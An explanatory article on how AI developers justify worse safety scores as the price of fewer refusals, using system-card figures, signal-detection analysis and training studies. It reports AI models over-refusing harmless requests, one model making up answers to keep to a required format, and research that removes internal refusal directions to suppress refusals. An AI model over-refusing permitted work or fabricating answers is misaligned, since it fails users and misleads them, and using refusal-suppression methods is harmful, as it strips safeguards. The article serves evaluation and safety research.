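# When AI developers explain worse safety scores as the price of fewer refusals or better instruction-following

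## What does a developer claim when it calls a worse safety score a trade-off?

When an AI company replaces a model, it usually publishes safety test results for both the old and new versions, and the newer model does worse on some of the tests. In June 2025, for instance, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 8.7 percentage points on written prompts and 12.9 points on prompts with images. Shortly before the figures, the *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) explains that Google had worked on making the model follow instructions and that its newer models were "more willing to engage with prompts that previous models may have incorrectly refused".

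A safety regression is a worse result than the predecessor model's on a test of harmful output. A developer that calls the regression a trade-off is claiming that it accepted the regression in return for something useful. This may be less over-refusal, meaning that the model refuses fewer harmless requests, or better instruction-following, meaning that the model does more fully what the user or the deploying business asked.

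### Where the scores come from

Developers publish these results in a document describing how they built and tested the model, which OpenAI and Anthropic call a system card and Google calls a model card. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) recounts that Google and other companies promised at an international summit to report their models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, which *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described as an apparent violation of such promises. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release. The cards matter because the developer usually holds the prompts, runs the tests and explains the results, and outsiders can seldom repeat the work.

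A harm score is any measure of how often a model gives answers that its developer's policy forbids. The tester sends the model a set of prompts, and a grader, usually another AI model but sometimes a person, decides whether each answer broke the policy. The score is the share of answers that passed or failed. One of the simplest such tests, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 blunt requests on topics such as self-harm, violence and illegal activity, and a classifier marks each reply safe or unsafe. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page lists the test as saturated, meaning that models now do so well on it that it hardly separates them. Developers' own sets are larger and harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic reports the share of replies that did not facilitate the harm, so higher is better.

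An over-refusal score comes from the same procedure with different prompts. Anthropic uses requests from the same 16 areas that touch on sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer, and reports the share the model declined, so lower is better. The public test OR-Bench reports the share accepted, so higher is better. Its prompts are safe but contain words or themes that can mislead a model into treating them as unsafe. In the version that aiXamine's *OR Bench* page describes, a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, classifies each reply as accepted or refused.

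Someone has to decide beforehand which prompts count as harmless, and that can be hard. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for a holiday or building explosives.

A model could get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, or a perfect over-refusal score by refusing none. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that measures both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

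A model's safety score means little unless it is compared with its predecessor's. OpenAI builds its main test set around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the error rates do not represent average use. A very safe model could score 0.90 on such a set. If two models answer the same prompts under the same grader, a difference between their scores is informative, and it matters to users because the new model often replaces the old one. The comparison holds only within one table. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and prompts change over time, so a score in last year's card is generally not comparable with one in this year's. Google publishes only the differences, so readers learn that violations rose by 8.7 points but not whether they rose from 2% or from 40%.

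### Four claims in one

The trade-off explanation sounds like a single assertion. It contains at least four:

1. Something on the helpful side improved.
2. The same change to the model produced both the improvement and the extra harmful answers.
3. The developer chose the cost, or knew of it and accepted it.
4. The improvement was worth the cost.

Suppose a developer replaces model A with model B. The share of harmful answers to harmful prompts rises from 5% to 8%, while refusals of harmless prompts that look suspicious fall from 10% to 4%. The developer describes the increase in harmful answers as a trade-off for fewer refusals.

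Suppose that the fall in refusals is an illusion. Model B no longer opens with an apology, so the grader counts its replies as answers, but they are too vague to help users. The developer may have accepted the worse safety score in good faith, but the change did not make the model more helpful, and the loss in safety brought no benefit in return. Because the rest of the trade-off claim depends on the improvement being real, there is good reason to check that first. The check is not always possible. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* announcement cited feedback that ChatGPT's previous model sometimes refused questions it should have been able to answer safely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledged regressions on sexual content and self-harm but gave no over-refusal rate for comparison. It also did not call the regressions a trade-off. The Decoder used that word in *OpenAI releases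 GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search*.

A better score and a worse one can have separate causes even when the rest of the trade-off claim is true. Say the developer retrained model B to stop refusing medical questions and also, to save money, dropped its safety examples in Hindi. The retraining reduced refusals, while the missing examples increased harmful answers, but only in Hindi. The developer saw both results before release and judged, correctly, that B was the better model on balance. Even so, dropping the Hindi examples did not help reduce refusals, so users could have had fewer refusals without the extra harmful answers.

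In published results, safety sometimes improves while helpfulness gets worse, and sometimes both improve, so two numbers in one table don't establish a common cause. A developer that claims a trade-off should give some evidence for the link. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's coding tool, but also over-refused more, which is the trade-off in reverse. In Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), however, violations fell and instruction-following improved relative to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

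If the retraining on medical questions did cause both score changes, but nobody ran the harmful prompts until a month after release, then the developer's claim to have made a choice is false, though Model B might still be worth having. A developer's own wording can reveal that it made no such choice. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 Instant resisted jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals) less well than its predecessor. It attributed some of the errors to grader problems and said the rest appeared to be a regression that OpenAI would investigate. A company that had knowingly accepted the regression would not usually need to investigate it.

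The last claim is that the exchange is worth it. Suppose that a million suspicious-looking requests arrive each day, that 1% of them are harmful, and that the test rates carry over to real use, which is a generous assumption. Model B then answers 59,400 more harmless requests a day than model A did and gives 300 more harmful answers, a ratio of 198 to one. Most people would accept that exchange if the harmful answers were rude poems. Most would reject it if they were workable instructions for poisoning somebody and the main benefit to harmless users was not having to rephrase a question. A developer can therefore decide badly even when the improvement is real, both changes have the same cause, and the decision was deliberate. Whether the exchange is worth it is partly a value judgement, and the two scores don't provide the information needed to make it.

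### Five other explanations

Developers seldom offer the trade-off explanation alone. Five others appear near it, and they differ in whether they concede that the model got worse.

One explanation other than a trade-off is that the grader was wrong. OpenAI manually reviewed GPT-5.2's failures on a self-harm test with images and found false positives (acceptable answers marked as violations). If such errors account for the whole change, the model did not get worse. Another explanation is that the change is noise. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's lower score on hateful image prompts as not statistically significant, but the model may still have got worse by less than the test can detect.

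Both of these explanations compete with the trade-off explanation, because a loss in safety that never happened needs no justification. A developer can consistently claim both measurement error and a trade-off only if they account for different violations, and then it matters how many violations each accounts for. Google wrote that its manual review had found the losses to be overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious", but it did not say how many fell into each group.

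A developer that calls violations mild concedes that the model got worse by the standard of its own policy, and argues about how much that matters. The argument is worth considering because a simple violation rate counts a lewd joke and a dangerous recipe alike. But it only concerns whether the trade-off was worth it, and has no bearing on the other three claims. It also depends on the developer's own reading of answers that outsiders mostly cannot see.

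A change of policy is harder to interpret, because a score can fall whether the developer tightens its rules or loosens them. When the developer tightens them, a model that behaves exactly like its predecessor scores lower than the predecessor did under the old rules. Anthropic introduced a new test of influence operations with Fable 5.1, and its updated criteria count partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful even if the model doesn't finish the task. A drop caused only by stricter marking is not evidence that the model got worse, and the developer can check for this by running the old model through the new test. When the developer loosens its rules and the grader still applies the old ones, the score drops although the model does what the company now wants. Whether the model got worse then depends on which policy one thinks is right. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations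 by 26.8%* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the model does not support adult content, which counts against the obvious explanation for its lower score on sexual content, that OpenAI had decided to allow more adult material.

OpenAI gave the remaining explanation for that score, that other safeguards catch the output. It said ChatGPT had system-level protections intended to reduce the behaviour. A developer that gives this explanation concedes that the model got worse and disputes only whether the product did. Anthropic measures the difference by testing the model both through the API, which other businesses build on, with no added instructions, and on its own site, Claude.ai, with the standing instructions it puts before every conversation there. API customers do not get those instructions by default, though Anthropic applies further safeguards in production. A developer that relies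 on this explanation therefore has to say which users the safeguards cover.

### Less over-refusal is not the same as better instruction-following

Fewer refusals and better instruction-following are different quantities, and they relate to harm differently. Google mentioned them close together, which makes them easy to read as one.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card describes it as refusing prompts "where an answer would not violate policies", so giving proper answers to those prompts adds no violations. If harmful answers increase when a model stops over-refusing, the increase must come from other prompts. Calling this a trade-off implies that something connects the two groups of prompts.

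Instruction-following has no such boundary. A request for a hateful speech is an instruction, and a model that writes the speech has followed it. A developer that measured obedience alone could therefore count the same answer as both a gain in instruction-following and a loss in safety. The two changes would have a common cause only because they were the same change, and the supposed benefit would be the harm itself. Google's measure covers the ability to follow instructions "while remaining safe", which guards against this only as well as the grader applies it. Even with a perfect grader, a higher score could come from better attention to length, format or tone, which would not show whether users with harmless requests meet fewer refusals.

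A model can get better at following instructions and still refuse too often. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reports a 10.9-point improvement in instruction-following over Gemini 1.5 Pro, but lists over-refusal as one of the model's main safety limitations. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 3.5 Flash* card has a line in its results table for unjustified refusals, tested on borderline prompts, where the Gemini 2.5 cards had one for instruction-following.

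Stricter instruction-following can also do damage where no refusal policy is involved. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Thinking questions about images after removing the images, and found that it was more likely than earlier models to make up an answer, partly because some prompts required a fixed output format, such as a single integer. Admitting that the image was missing would have been honest but would have broken the instruction. OpenAI describes how strictly to prioritize instruction-following over other aims as an open trade-off in training. This is a real choice, but a lower over-refusal rate would not be evidence that a developer had chosen well.

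## Why can fewer refusals mean more harmful answers?

A model that stops refusing some harmless requests may also start answering harmful ones, because the two can look alike. One harmless prompt in OR-Bench asks how to create a convincing online persona for a prank. A fraudster looking for victims on a dating site could send almost the same sentence, and the model often has no other information to judge by.

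Suppose a model scores each request for how suspicious it looks and refuses those that score above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so wherever the threshold is set, the model refuses some harmless requests and answers some harmful ones. Raising the threshold reduces unjustified refusals but increases harmful answers. If the developer changed nothing else, the higher threshold would cause both results, and the trade-off explanation would be true.

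The overlap can also change. A model that gets better at reading context scores the prankster and the fraudster further apart, so it can refuse fewer harmless requests without answering more harmful ones. If it gets worse at reading context, it makes more errors at any threshold. Refusal rates therefore depend on both the refusal threshold and discrimination, meaning how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. A change in one rate alone doesn't show which of the two changed.

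### Separating the threshold from discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions such as an eyewitness's choice from a line-up, separates the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into the point on a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2.05. The conversion matters because equal differences in percentage points are not equally hard to produce. Raising a rate from 94% to 99% takes a shift of the bell curve about six times as large as raising it from 50% to 55%.

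Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average harmful request and the average harmless one, in standard deviations of the suspicion score. At a d′ of 0, the model refuses both kinds equally often. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. The model leans towards refusing when c is negative and towards answering when c is positive. The formulas assume that both groups of scores follow bell curves of the same width.

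If an old model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, its d′ is about 2.93, because z(95%) is 1.64 and z(10%) is −1.28. The developer wants to cut harmless refusals to 2%. If only the threshold moves, d′ stays at 2.93. Since z(2%) is −2.05, z for harmful refusals must then be 0.87, so the model would refuse 81% of harmful requests. If the new model refuses 2% of harmless requests but only 70% of harmful ones, its d′ is about 2.58.

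| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Old model, threshold raised | 81% | 2% | 2.93 | 0.59 |
| New model | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 |

The new model answers 25 points more of the harmful requests than the old one did. The threshold explains about 14 of those points and lost discrimination the other 11. Users with harmless requests got nothing in return for the 11 points, because the old model could have offered them the same 2% while answering 19% of harmful requests instead of 30%. (The new model's c is higher than the middle row's, although both refuse 2% of harmless requests, because its two averages lie closer together and the midpoint has moved.)

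The split depends on the over-refusal rate at which the models are compared. If the new model's threshold were lowered until it refused 10% of harmless requests, it would refuse about 90% of harmful ones, only 5 points below the old model. Losing some ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests increases harmful answers more when the threshold is high. The 11-point figure is more relevant for judging a release because it applies at the over-refusal rate the developer chose.

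Each further reduction in over-refusal also adds more harmful answers than the last. When the old model goes from refusing 10% of harmless requests to refusing 9%, the share of harmful requests it answers rises by about 0.6 percentage points. Going from 3% to 2% raises that share by more than 4 points, and going on to 1% would raise it by another 8. The middle row of the table is one point on the model's trade-off curve, the set of all pairs of refusal rates that it can reach by moving its threshold alone. The curve is steep where over-refusal is low, so a developer whose model seldom refuses harmless requests should expect a large rise in harmful answers from making it refuse even fewer.

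A model can have a worse harm score than its predecessor and still be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the earlier example, model B answered 8% of harmful requests, compared with 5% for model A, but it refused only 4% of harmless requests, compared with 10%. Moving model A's threshold far enough to reach that 4% would have raised its harmful answers to 12%. Model B's d′ is also higher, at 3.16 against 2.93, and the developer used this improvement to reduce refusals.

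### Prompts mostly move the threshold, but models differ in discrimination

The best direct evidence on which of the two quantities changes comes from experiments with system prompts, the standing instructions a business puts before a conversation. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt. One kind told the model to answer directly where possible, another to refuse anything that might enable harm, and others to ask for clarification or offer safe alternatives. Each kind came in three degrees of clarity and several wordings. The requests stayed the same, so any change in refusals came from the prompt. Ten models with public weights received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, which pairs safe prompts that sound dangerous with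 unsafe ones.

The kind of prompt explained 29% of the variation in the threshold left over by other factors, but only 8% of the variation in d′. The prompt's clarity explained 19% of the variation in the threshold and about 1% in d′, which was not statistically significant. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusing prompts, where the average threshold (c) was 0.30, than under the answering prompts, where it was 0.55. At a d′ of 2.4, which is near the average, a model with the first threshold would refuse 81% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, while a model with the second would refuse 74% and 4%. A business that tells its chatbot to be more forthcoming should therefore expect some extra harmful answers as well as fewer refusals.

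Differences between models were much larger. The choice of model explained 91% of the remaining variation in d′ and 94% in the threshold. The ten fully tested models ranged in d′ from 0.98 to 3.02. This matters for the trade-off explanation because a developer that releases a new model has changed far more than a prompt, so a difference in refusal rates between two models may not be a threshold shift. Any shift has to be calculated from each model's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests.

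In the study, d′ fell from 2.29 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by further training the Llama model on the output of its own reasoning model. A threshold shift cannot account for this fall, though some of it may be artificial. Gupta and Tanwisuth limited these answers to 512 tokens (word fragments), so a model that reasons at length could run out of room before it refuses.

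The study's figures for individual frontier models deserve less weight. Because of cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to support the ranking that puts Gemini well ahead. The grader was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which saw the answers but not the requests. After a second round of grading for disputed cases, its labels matched one human rater's on 72 of 105 answers. Agreement was higher on the answers that the rater called refusals, where the labels matched on 18 of 21. The main result, that prompts affected the threshold more than discrimination, is more reliable. It held when Gupta and Tanwisuth dropped the frontier models, and when they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests.

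Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, found much the same with a different intervention and larger samples. They attached a blank white image to 1,319 harmless and 655 harmful requests from OR-Bench and tested 17 models, some with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 configurations. The image clearly shifted the threshold in 17 configurations, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. In all 14 configurations where refusal rates clearly changed for both harmless and harmful requests, the two rates moved in the same direction, as expected if the threshold had shifted.

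Two of their models show the difference between a trade-off and a loss. With the blank image, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused fewer harmless requests (4.8%, down from 20.9%) and fewer harmful ones (29.3%, down from 61.8%). Its d′ was 1.11 before and 1.12 after, so essentially all of the change came from the threshold. Pixtral-12B also refused fewer harmful requests (23.8%, down from 48.2%), but it refused slightly more harmless ones, and its d′ fell from 1.75 to 1.02. Refusals of harmful requests fell sharply in both models, so that rate alone can't distinguish a trade-off from a loss.

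### How training moves the threshold

A model's refusal threshold usually emerges from the examples developers train it on and the answers they reward, rather than being set directly. Early reports on chat models describe how developers first encountered the trade-off between refusals and harmful answers.

Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Anthropic's early assistants using people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model learned to predict those choices, and the assistants learned to write answers that it scored highly. Many of the resulting assistants overreacted to anything sensitive, for instance by recommending therapy to users who expressed any distress. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. An assistant can score very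 well on hostile prompts just by recognizing them and replying that it can't answer, whereas being helpful requires a good answer to each different question.

Their data made this worse because, on hostile prompts, the workers had picked the more harmful answer of each pair. The assistant learned what to avoid but never saw what a good reply looked like. *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's follow-up, added that the workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary helpfulness prompts. This mainly raised the threshold, though the more varied data may also have improved discrimination.

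Meta measured the effect of safety data the following year. It trained six versions of its model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples and gave each a different share of about 100,000 safety examples, from none to all. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that unjustified refusals rose with the amount of safety data, from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. One version refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a kind of sweet, and warned the user about cocaine. On ordinary prompts, the rate rose only from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight.

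The average helpfulness score stayed flat across the six versions, so a developer looking only at that average would have missed the extra refusals. A developer that later removed them might not have seen the average improve either. Over-refusal is concentrated in the small share of requests that resemble harmful ones, so a general helpfulness test can't show whether a developer that accepted worse safety scores got fewer needless refusals in return. Meta tracked safety with another model's scores rather than a refusal rate, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the change came from a shift in the threshold for refusing.

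For Llama 3, Meta trained models of different sizes on many mixtures of safety and helpfulness data and plotted policy violations against unjustified refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found that larger models struck a better balance between the two because they were better at telling hostile prompts from borderline ones. The 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data to be about as safe as the 70-billion-parameter one. The data mixture determines how a given model balances violations against refusals, but the model's size also affects how good that balance can be. If a developer replaces a large model with a smaller, cheaper one, the new model could be worse at telling hostile prompts from borderline ones, even with the same training data.

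The threshold can also be set in a filter separate from the chat model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3. In English, filtering both requests and answers cut violations by 86% and roughly doubled unjustified refusals. Filtering answers alone cut violations by 75% and raised unjustified refusals by just 25%, probably because harm is easier to recognize in an answer than in a request. Filters now produce many of the refusals in some products. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of the prompts in the hard version of OR-Bench, while a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%. A developer could sharply cut that over-refusal rate by adjusting the classifier, without retraining the model.

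Later experiments explain why training on safety examples also makes models refuse harmless requests. The models learn to associate refusal with the harmless details of harmful prompts as well as with the harm itself. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took models that refused very little and trained them to refuse harmful prompts. They then removed the harmful part of each training prompt and kept the rest, so a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help opening one legally. Before training, a version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these harmless prompts. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them. It still refused 71% when harmless examples carried four-fifths of the weight in training.

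In the most extreme recent case, nearly all the apparent gain in safety came from refusing more requests, harmful and harmless alike. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its unsafe answers on three broader tests of harm fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals of the safe XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%. If one counts every safe answer as a refusal, which is only roughly right, the model became slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, with d′ falling from about 2.7 to 2.3.

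The same experiment also produced the opposite result when López-Ávila and colleagues added pairs of training prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, so that the model had to learn the difference. On new pairs, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. If only the refusal threshold had shifted, refusals of harmful prompts would have fallen to about 54%. The harm score got worse by 4 points, but d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts, rose from about 1.8 to 2.9. So the choice of training examples matters as well as their number. The form of the examples also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models answered more harmless prompts that look harmful if their training refusals gave only a reason, without a stock statement of refusal.

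Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in some situations but not others. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tested models that score answers during training, as in Bai and colleagues' method. As expected, models trained on harmlessness did worse than those trained on helpfulness when an appropriate answer was better than a refusal. But they did better on tests that penalize answers that only seem helpful. The conflict is greatest on borderline requests, where it is unclear whether the model should answer at all.

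### Do both kinds of refusal share a mechanism inside the model?

So far, the threshold only describes errors, and a model might make the same errors without containing anything like a threshold. Researchers have looked for one in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They average the activations for prompts the model should refuse, then subtract the average for harmless prompts. They can add the resulting direction to the activations to increase refusals, or remove it to reduce them.

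Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated 11 such directions for different kinds of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice and questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed considerably, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. Joad and colleagues call this "a shared one-dimensional control knob", and it is very close to a literal refusal threshold. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusal.

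Developers may be able to reduce over-refusal without giving up safety, because unjustified refusals are partly distinct from refusals of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B shared one direction in the model's internal representations whatever the task, but unjustified refusals depended on the task. For example, the model treated a request to translate an alarming sentence differently from a request to judge its sentiment. The two kinds of refusal had a similarity of only 0.41.

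When Maskey and colleagues removed the shared direction, unjustified refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but refusals of harmful requests fell further, from 65% to 20%. A method that adjusted the activations for each task separately eliminated the unjustified refusals and left refusals of harmful requests at 30%. Both methods greatly reduced safety, but the targeted one did better on both measures. A developer that suppresses refusals in general may therefore lose more safety than the overlap between requests requires. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from small models and 48 unjustified refusals, all in translation or sentiment analysis.

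A model may also recognize harm and answer anyway. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, with harmfulness appearing at the end of the user's instruction and refusal later. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a fall in refusals could mean either that the model no longer recognizes the harm or that it no longer acts on it, and refusal rates can't distinguish the two. The remedies differ, since a model that has stopped recognizing harm needs better safety data. Zhang and colleagues' blank images seem to affect the later step, because an image placed after the request can't change how the model processed the request but still changed how often it refused.

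A low d′ means that a model's refusals don't track harm well, though the model may still understand which requests are harmful. That is usually enough to judge a release, because users receive only the model's answers.

### Where signal detection breaks down

The calculation counts each answer as either a refusal or not, but many answers fall between refusal and full compliance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models complied with 21% of requests in a test of refusals, and that about a fifth of those answers complied only partially. If a new model stops flatly refusing a question about explosives and explains the safety rules instead, a grader that checks for refusals records a lower H. Both d′ and the refusal rate then fall, although the answer did no harm. OpenAI's safe-completions produce such replies by design, because they are designed to give the most helpful answer that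 policy allows.

Gupta and Tanwisuth counted safe partial help as not refusing, but their grader agreed with the human rater on only 5 of 27 such answers. A developer's harm score avoids part of this problem because it measures whether the answer broke the policy. The share of harmful requests that got an acceptable answer can then replace H, though some of those answers were not refusals.

The assumption that both bell curves have the same width strongly affects how much of the 25-point loss is attributed to a threshold shift and how much to lost discrimination. Harmful requests might vary less than harmless ones in how suspicious they look, or more, if they range from blunt demands to careful disguises. If the scores of harmful requests in the worked example are only 0.7 times as spread out as those of harmless ones, raising the old model's threshold reduces its refusals of harmful requests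 from 95% to 71%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. If they are 1.5 times as spread out, the old model still refuses 87% at the raised threshold, and lost discrimination accounts for 17 points, compared with 11 with equal widths.

To tell which assumption is right, we would need a model's pair of refusal rates at several thresholds, but developers usually publish only one pair. A fall in d′ from 2.93 to 2.58 is therefore a reason to ask the developer for more evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model got worse. A fall like Pixtral's can't be a trade-off under any choice of widths, because Pixtral refused fewer harmful requests and no fewer harmless ones.

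Rates near 0% or 100% cause the opposite problem, because tiny differences change d′ a lot. Raising a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 99% to 99.9% increases d′ by 0.76, more than twice the difference between the old and new models in the example, though it changes only nine answers in a test with 1,000 harmful prompts. At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers add half a refusal to each refusal count and one request to each total. This correction makes d′ depend on the size of the test. A model that makes no mistakes on 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests gets a d′ of about 3.6, while one that makes no mistakes on 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests gets about 6.0.

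Many current models are in this range on older tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, the models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, or one to seven prompts. That leaves almost no room to show that a new model refuses less. The same models refused 15.2% to 45.2% of prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests. But a harder set also lowers d′ for every model, so d′, like the scores, isn't comparable across tests.

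## Can a model improve on both sides at once?

A trade-off curve describes one model trained in one way. A developer can change the curve by retraining the model to better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or to give a safer answer when it can't tell. Needless refusals and harmful answers may then both become rarer. Researchers call a change that makes one measure better and none worse a Pareto improvement.

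A loss of safety is forced if no method available to the developer would have achieved the same gain without it, and contingent otherwise. Whether a loss is forced therefore depends on which of the developer's constraints are treated as fixed. A team that has finished its model and can only edit the system prompt will usually lose some safety when it reduces refusals. If the same team had three more months and different training examples, it might achieve the same reduction without losing any safety.

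A tension between helpfulness and safety doesn't by itself explain a worse safety score. Power and fuel economy are also in tension in cars, yet engines have improved on both for decades, so a new car that burns more fuel may have a worse engine rather than a more powerful one.

### The tension is real, but some models handle it much better

If every model sat on the same curve, the models that refused the fewest harmless requests would give the most harmful answers. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with public weights and found almost no correlation between the two errors (r = −0.032). Four of their results on OR-Bench explain why:

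| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Llama and DeepSeek fit a tradeoff between safety and needless refusals, but Qwen and Airavata don't. Qwen was about as safe as Llama while refusing a fourteenth as many harmless requests, and Airavata was far worse than Qwen on both measures. The study's two AI graders often disagreed about which answers were harmful, so the small gap between Qwen and Llama in the last column means little. The gap in needless refusals is more reliable because the graders agreed closely on those.

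A single developer may still face the trade-off. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) likewise found no overall relation between the two errors across 72 models (ρ = −0.099). But within families of models that seldom broke the rules, the more cautious versions tended to refuse harmless instructions more often. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them, more than other Claude models. Differences in quality between developers can therefore obscure a trade-off that each developer faces. When a company replaces its own model, the comparison is within one developer, so a trade-off is a plausible explanation for the new model's scores, but Qwen's result is a reason to ask whether the company could have achieved a better trade-off curve.

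### Rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment

OpenAI has spent several years looking for better trade-offs between safety and helpfulness. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) replaced human safety ratings with short statements about an answer, such as "contains an apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and during training a weighted sum of these estimates is added to the usual helpfulness score. Refusing a harmless request therefore gets a lower reward than answering it, and a preachy refusal gets a lower reward than a plain one.

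Human reviewers found that a model trained on human safety ratings gave no unsafe answers but refused 15.3% of harmless requests. The rule-based model refused only 3.0%, but 2.7% of its answers were unsafe. Mu and colleagues combined the two rates into an F1 score, an average that penalizes a low value on either side. The rule-based model scored 97.1 and the other model 91.7. Because F1 weighs the two errors equally, someone who minds an unsafe answer much more than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the other model. The comparison therefore shows a trade-off, though an attractive one.

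In the same study, Mu and colleagues found a clear trade-off between safety and needless refusals when they varied the ratio of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer. When they used a larger model to grade the statements, needless refusals fell while safety stayed about the same. Adding the rules to a reward model built on outdated safety data reduced both unsafe answers and needless refusals. An early model trained on the human ratings refused every harmless request in the evaluation because the ratings included too few examples of refusals marked as bad. A developer that had stopped there could have described those refusals as a necessary result of making the model safer, although the gap in the data caused them.

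OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) introduces a method that gives the model the text of the safety policy. A reasoning model first answers prompts that include the relevant policy. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In a further stage, a grader with access to the policy rewards good answers. OpenAI described the resulting model, o1, as a Pareto improvement over GPT-4o.

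On text prompts, o1 improved on both sides. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that safe answers on a difficult set of harmful requests rose from 71.3% to 92%, and acceptance of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 92.4% to 94%. On prompts with images, acceptance of harmless requests doubled from 48% to 96%, but safe answers fell from 99% to 96%.

The image result is a safety regression, but o1 probably still had the better curve. By the bell-curve calculation, GPT-4o would have answered safely only about 70% of the time if it had reached 96% acceptance by moving its threshold alone. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, including its ability to reason at length.

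### Safe-completions grade the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment still taught a model to choose between complying and refusing. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI argued that this choice works badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. They gave o3, a model trained to refuse, two versions of a question about igniting a firework charge from a distance, both asking for the same technical details. o3 answered one in full and flatly refused the other, which was worded slightly more suspiciously. Anyone with bad intentions could have got the details by rephrasing. With such a system, policy writers can either have the model refuse a whole subject, such as virology, or accept that it will give some dangerous answers.

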